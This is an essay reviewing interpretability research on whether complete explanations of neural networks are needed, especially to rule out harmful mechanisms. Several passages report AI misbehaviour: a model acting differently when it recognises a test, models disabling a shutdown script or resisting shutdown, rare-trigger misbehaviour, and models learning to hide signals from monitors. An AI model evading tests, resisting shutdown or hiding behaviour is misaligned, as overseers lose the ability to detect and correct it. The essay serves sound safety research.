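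The type of intervention matters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* warns that counterfactual tests can miss some causes entirely when several are present and each is sufficient on its own, as A and B are. The table for that network avoids this mistake because it compares each circuit's response with the network's and includes the case where A is set to 1.

Running more interventions doesn't help if every rival explanation predicts the same results. In the dispute over networks that combine permutations, compact proofs revealed more than interventions did.

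If researchers allow only linear maps, Sutter and colleagues' theorem no longer applies, and a high score is more informative. But the score can't justify the restriction. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think that the network represents the relevant features linearly, and they cite evidence that networks represent some concepts in other ways. Without such a reason, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled rule for doing so. Researchers working on probes, which are small models trained to read information from activations, met the same problem years earlier and never solved it.

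Testing on new names, objects and sentence structures is probably the best safeguard available, because it exposed both the lookup-table maps and the risk of learning a direction from one pair of facts. However, it won't distinguish between two explanations that both generalise.

### Explanations that can coexist

Having more than one correct explanation is often harmless. Sun and Toneva define an interpretation of a circuit as a simpler causal model that abstracts it and whose output stays within a chosen error of the circuit's output across the task. By this definition, every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and researchers can produce others by choosing coarser variables. So interpretations can't be unique unless researchers fix the level of detail.

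Two explanations conflict only if they can't both be true of the same network. The clearest sign is that they predict different results for the same intervention. Some of the pairs in this literature conflict and others don't:

| Pair of explanations | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|
| Why "Mary" rather than "John", and why "Mary" rather than "the" | No, they answer different questions |
| A circuit of attention heads, and an account of the weights inside those heads | No, if the second account implies the first |
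| AND and NAND readings of a neuron, with the convention reversed throughout | No, they differ in notation |
| "A carries the signal" and "B carries the signal" | Only if either claims to be the whole mechanism |
| Attention multiplies two numbers' positions on a circle, and attention adds them | Yes, for any one network |

Choosing a contrast doesn't resolve the conflict over A and B. If someone asks why the output is 1 rather than 0, the natural comparison is with a run in which X is 0, and both A and B differ between those runs. The complete answer mentions both nodes, so the circuit with only A is an incomplete explanation rather than one of several valid ones that reflect different perspectives.

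An idealised template can sometimes be correct even when the tests can't single out one explanation. If several sets of neurons could each carry the repeated name, researchers might include in the template only the claim that some signal about the name reaches the name movers, without specifying which neurons carry it. That claim would be true under every candidate explanation, provided they all share this step, which researchers have to check.

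### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, think that many disputes arise because researchers make stronger claims than their evidence supports. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example:

- Association: some activations predict whether the model will refuse. This supports the claim that one can read refusal from that layer, but not that the layer computes it.
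- Intervention: changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. This supports a claim about the tested prompts and changes, but not that researchers have found the only refusal mechanism or that the effect will extend to new kinds of attack.
- Counterfactual: on a particular prompt where the model complied, a specific change would have made it refuse. This supports a claim about that run, but not about other prompts.

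Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Circuit discovery usually provides evidence from the second rung, that ablating the circuit changes behaviour on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues say researchers often go on to describe the circuit as a key mediator of the behaviour, which requires stronger evidence. The evidence for automatically generated descriptions of features is weaker still. These descriptions may predict when a feature will be active, but that shows only an association.

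Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic about the simplest cases. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything before it identical, whereas a doctor can't go back and give the same patient a different drug. It is still difficult to know that the change corresponds to a human concept, such as "the request looked harmful", and to nothing else.

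Climbing the ladder also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state the set of explanations their evidence can't tell apart, which they call an equivalence class. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The two look and weigh the same, but a magnet separates them. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can show which of the two a feature represents. For the XOR network, the accurate result would be "these neurons, connected in one of the following ways".

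### Settling for prediction and control

Another response is to stop looking for the true explanation. Joshi and colleagues describe a move towards pragmatic interpretability, whose supporters judge methods by measurable results and don't require them to explain the model. On this view, it doesn't matter if two different circuits predict the same outputs. Adolfi and colleagues take a similar attitude to quasi-minimal circuits, which may contain useless parts but still let people identify a neuron whose removal will break the circuit.

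But good prediction doesn't ensure control. The circuit with only A predicts every output of the network with A and B. Someone who used it to switch the output off would set A to 0 and fail, because B would still carry the signal. A false explanation can also give control, as when a patch works through a dormant pathway. That may be enough for someone who only wants to change the output, until the pathway behaves differently on a new kind of input.

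Whether rival explanations matter in practice depends on where they disagree. If they make the same predictions about every input and intervention a user will need, the user can pick the more convenient one. But the usual tests cover a limited set of prompts and a few kinds of intervention, so two circuits that score equally on them can still make different predictions about a case the user cares about.

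## When is a complete account needed?

How much of a model an explanation has to cover depends on what people want to do with it. Someone who asks why a model gave a particular answer can often stop after finding one difference-maker. Someone who wants to show that the model contains no harmful mechanism has much further to go:

| Use | What the explanation has to include | What a gap can lead to |
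|---|---|---|
| Explaining one output | A difference-maker for the chosen contrast | Little, as long as nobody changes the question |
| Predicting outputs on new inputs | Whatever affects the output across those inputs | Some wrong predictions |
| Repairing a fault | Every route that can produce the fault, and the other jobs those parts do | The fault returns, or the repair causes a new one |
| Showing that a harmful mechanism is absent | Everything that could produce the harm on any input | The harmful mechanism is in the gap |

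*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) discusses a failure of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. The label is a good answer to the question of why CLIP answered "phone" rather than "apple", and researchers can find that answer without looking inside the model.

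Predicting how CLIP will treat new images takes more than explaining one error. Knowing that a label on an apple misled the model isn't enough to predict whether a shop sign or a handwritten note would do the same. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to written words as well as pictures, which makes it easy to predict that words will mislead the model in many kinds of image. This account covers only a small part of CLIP, and it could be useful even if it were wrong about some images.

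Someone who wants to fix the fault has to find every route by which a written word can affect the classification. Otherwise, other parts of the network may take over when one part is disabled, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. It also matters what else the neurons do, because removing them could do more harm than the labels did if CLIP relies on them to recognise real phones.

Kästner and Crook then imagine a system with a similar weakness scanning for weapons at an airport. Its operators would want to know that neither a label nor anything else could make it overlook a gun.

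### Ruling out a harmful mechanism

To show that a model contains a mechanism, researchers only have to find it. To show that it doesn't, they have to rule the mechanism out everywhere:

1. Suppose researchers have explained part of a model and found nothing harmful there.
2. The whole model is free of harmful mechanisms only if the unexplained remainder doesn't contain one and can't form one together with the explained parts.
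3. A high faithfulness score for the explained part doesn't establish this, because a harmful mechanism might be inactive on every prompt in the test.
4. Researchers therefore have to explain the remainder too, or show in some other way that it can't produce the harm.

Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, which occurs in one prompt in a million. A test on 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including the phrase. An explanation that left out the mechanism behind the misbehaviour could still match the model on 99.9999% of prompts.

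Step 4 lets researchers bound the remainder without explaining it, as compact proofs do. The remainder's behaviour doesn't matter if it can never put a harmful answer ahead of a safe one. A complete account for this purpose has to explain or bound everything relevant to the harm, but it doesn't have to interpret every weight.

An incomplete search can still provide some evidence that a mechanism is absent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a harmful mechanism, and researchers who would recognise it examine 90% of the model and find nothing. If the mechanism was equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it exists falls to about 1%. But if such a mechanism had a 90% chance of being in the 10% they couldn't interpret, the chance falls only to about 9%.

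The second case is worrying because an account's gaps may be concentrated where the danger is, as with the error nodes on the scrambled request for malicious software.

Even a complete account of a model might not be enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people usually interact with a system whose software may run the model many times, give it tools or connect it to other models. They compare such a system to a flock of birds, which is hard to understand by studying each bird separately. A proof that one model contains no harmful mechanism wouldn't rule out harm from several such models working together.

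### The pragmatic programme

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for complete accounts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind stopped aiming for them. They now start from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and measure progress towards it with a proxy task, an objective test on today's models. In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. By this standard, an explanation succeeds if it helps with the task, however much of the model it leaves out.

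The main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. It had become much better at recognising tests, and when it noticed one, it chose the most ethical action. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being in a test. When they subtracted that direction, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time.

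They had derived this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into features, did no better, despite the great effort researchers had put into them. The DeepMind team concludes that a very incomplete understanding was enough.

Subtracting the direction showed that the tests were misleading, but not how much misaligned behaviour remained hidden, because it only partly solved the problem. The DeepMind team also mentions another possible explanation, that the direction represented ideas related to misalignment and subtracting it caused some of the bad behaviour, though they don't think this happened. Ruling it out would require knowing more about what the direction does, so a more complete account would help here even with a pragmatic goal.

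In another case, the DeepMind team explained a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The explanation is convincing for Gemini, but it doesn't cover every model. The research organisation Palisade later found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

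The team gives several reasons to think near-complete accounts of large models are far out of reach. Learned features leave substantial errors that show no sign of going away, and self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret. Models also increasingly work over many steps, with random sampling and outside tools, which makes their behaviour more complex. Inherently interpretable models are still too expensive to compete with the most capable ones.

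They suspect that networks have some legible structure, which contains the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affects performance. Interpretability has succeeded mostly with the legible structure, and they are willing to "ignore/bound the messy heuristics". This is close to a defence of idealised templates. But ruling out a harmful mechanism requires a bound on the tail, because ignoring the tail doesn't support that conclusion.

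The DeepMind team concedes that it is giving up in a strictly technical sense, but replies that it doesn't need near-complete reverse engineering to make advanced AI go well. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a different objection, that research on a model's internals takes more resources than testing its outputs, yet pragmatists judge both by the same results. They may therefore keep whatever research scores well, even if it produces little understanding. The DeepMind team can answer that a proxy task may test understanding, as the search for a hidden goal does.

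### The ambitious programme

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal, "to fully understand how neural networks work", a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging software with print statements, which reveal a few values at a time and can mislead, whereas a proper debugger quickly shows a programmer which assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks full understanding matters most when researchers can't distinguish between hypotheses from behaviour alone, for example when a model might be secretly working against its developers. People who know why a safety method works also have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

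Gao suggests two ways to measure progress. One is to replace a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations of its features, and check that the model still performs as well. The other is to apply causal scrubbing or something stricter to its circuits. Neither defines full understanding exactly. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures Gao's team can devise, so researchers have to use weaker measures and gradually make them stricter.

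Gao's main evidence is that circuits have become much simpler. The heads in the two-names circuit have 1,664 channels in total, while OpenAI's sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao hopes this approach could lead to a fully interpretable model on the scale of 2018's GPT-1.

OpenAI trained the sparse models to have simple circuits, and nobody did this for GPT-2 small, which makes the comparison less impressive. Gao acknowledges the difference and guesses that researchers could extend the methods to existing models. Even in the sparse models, neurons chosen at random are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

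One commenter on Gao's post argued that full understanding is probably impossible. If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about a model, the model contains too much detail for anyone to remember. If the person may look up the details relevant to each question, a perfect answer still requires all the detail, because they must show that no hidden structure elsewhere makes the answer wrong. If a good but fallible answer is enough, self-repair makes even that difficult, and the goal no longer seems very different from the pragmatic one.

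Explaining a single output does not require ruling out hidden structure everywhere in the network. A researcher can run the prompt, change every part of the network that the explanation leaves out, and check whether the output changes, without knowing what those parts do. But nobody can repeat this test for every possible prompt, so a claim that a mechanism is absent does require ruling out hidden structure everywhere.

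Another commenter defended the ambitious programme because researchers using pragmatic methods often find a signal of bad behaviour and then train against it. This can teach a model to hide the signal, whereas a deeper account might let researchers correct the cause of the behaviour.

The DeepMind team has better evidence for most practical uses, since its examples come from large models that people used. Gao argues more convincingly about what it would take to rule out a harmful mechanism, but circuits for a few behaviours in small models are not nearly enough to do that. The two programmes are less opposed than they seem. The DeepMind team calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want it to stop, though it would judge that work, too, by its results on tasks.

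### Debuggability

A proposal from January 2026 would judge explanations by whether people can use them to find and repair faults. It sets out three stages:

1. Localisation: identify the mechanism responsible for a behaviour, and search for inputs where the behaviour occurs without the mechanism or the mechanism is active without the behaviour.
2. Intervention: change the mechanism so that the fault disappears without damaging anything else.
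3. Certification: prove a claim about every input in a specified domain, such as that the model never produces a harmful token there.

The proposal doesn't require a single correct explanation, since several descriptions could all support a successful repair. It also abandons the goal of proving that a large language model is safe on every input. In the proposal's analogy, nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash, but programmers can prove that particular routines won't misuse memory.

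Within its chosen domain, this standard is more demanding than Gao's measures, because a single exception refutes a proof but barely changes an average score. It narrows the domain that needs a complete account, but the account of that domain must still be complete. The choice of domain therefore matters a great deal, because a proof about two-name sentences doesn't cover a request for malicious software, and the public will send prompts that the proof doesn't cover.

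### Understanding the whole system

Kästner and Crook had already argued for broad accounts in 2024. They criticise a "divide-and-conquer" strategy in which researchers choose a separate explanation method for each situation and never learn how the whole system works. They want a holistic explanation, which captures the entire functional structure of a trained model and so covers more than what the field calls a global explanation. For example, a chart of how one input feature affects a model's outputs on average is global but leaves out how the model's parts work together.

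People who call for complete accounts do so mainly for safety. Developers can't test every input, so they need to know how a system works to anticipate failures on untested inputs. The European Union's AI Act also expects people who oversee high-risk systems to properly understand the systems' capacities and limitations.

The CLIP example supports looking inside a model, but it gives less support to the demand for a holistic account, because a few neurons were enough to explain the failure. A better argument for breadth is that nobody knows in advance which neurons will matter. Kästner and Crook don't ask for every detail, since they say that what counts as relevant depends on a person's interests and that systems in low-stakes settings need less explanation.

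For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, too, a guarantee about a critical system calls for a very precise explanation, while monitoring or steering a model may need much less. In their work on explanatory virtues, which are qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true, they also give a reason to leave details out. A good explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that no small change to it would increase this quantity:

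log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data, and complexity can be measured as the number of bits needed to state the explanation. Suppose that adding a detail makes each of 1,000 independent observations 1% more probable. This raises the log probability of the data by about 14 bits, so the detail is worth including if it takes 10 bits to state, but not if it takes 20.

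This rule is sensible for most purposes but dangerous when the aim is to rule out harm. Including a mechanism that was inactive in all 1,000 observations doesn't make the explanation more accurate, so the rule favours leaving it out, however harmful it is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value fruitfulness, which is an explanation's success on data that was unavailable when it was devised. Testing on new data would reveal the mechanism only if that data happened to activate it.

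### Could people understand everything a network learns?

A complete account is of limited use if it depends on ideas that people can't grasp even with effort and a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts. A model may use many concepts that are new to people, as the networks that add numbers on a circle did to some extent, but people might be able to learn most of them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a conjecture called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and the weak version is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either is true, and they leave it to others to define the class and look for a proof. They think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak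 version is true.

The weak version would be enough to explain most outputs and make many predictions, but not to rule out a harmful mechanism, which could depend on the part that nobody understands. Ruling one out would require the strong version or a bound on what the alien concepts can do.

Understanding each part also doesn't amount to understanding the whole. Craver holds that an ideally complete description of a mechanism would not illuminate it for human readers, and this applies especially to large models. Reading the labels for the 30 million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder, at one per second for eight hours a day, would take almost three years, and the reader would still know nothing about how the features interact.

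### Looking outside the model

Pafla and colleagues think that a model's internals are usually the wrong place to look for the explanations ordinary users need. In their view, people understand something when they can act on it, check it and correct it together. In their invented example, patients at a clinic take numbered tickets, and an AI system calls the numbers out of order. The system displays a message that it has put more serious cases first, but the patients keep arguing.

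A clerk then announces that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be emergencies and that ticket order will resume with number 10. The patients sit down. Her explanation works because they now know what to expect and what to do. It doesn't describe the system's internals, and a complete account of its weights would have been useless to them.

This argument is persuasive about the people in the waiting room. But the clerk couldn't tell them whether the system also favours certain patients for a reason nobody has noticed. An auditor would have to look for that in the system's decisions, and perhaps in its internals if the bias appeared only in rare cases. Pafla and colleagues accept that looking inside a model can help with auditing and debugging, so their argument is mostly about a different use of explanations.

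### Letting tools hold the detail

Perhaps nobody has to understand a complete account if software can store it and people can ask questions about it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for memory devices and other tools in the strong version of their conjecture. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) goes further and considers methods for querying and editing a model in ordinary language, which could be used by, for example, a doctor using an AI system for diagnosis. These methods would suit someone who wants to explain one output, because they could test an answer by changing the input or the part of the model that the answer mentions.

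It is hard to know whether a summary is right. The agenda warns that the explanations models write, including their step-by-step reasoning, do not reliably show what happens inside them, and it calls for deeper mechanistic checks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a similar problem with tools that put activations into words. The descriptions can contain fabricated thoughts of the kind people want the tools to monitor, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description.

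A summary also leaves things out, so it too has the problem of an unexplained remainder. If an AI system examines every part of a model and reports that it found nothing harmful, the report depends on what the system counts as harmful and whether it would recognise an unfamiliar mechanism. If the system and the model had similar training, they may also share blind spots.

People could rely on such a report with more confidence if the AI system also produced a proof that a much simpler program could check. They would still need to understand the exact claim and have good reason to trust the checker, but they wouldn't need to follow every step of the proof. Compact proofs already work this way for very small networks, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that nobody yet knows how to scale the method to much larger models and still get useful guarantees.
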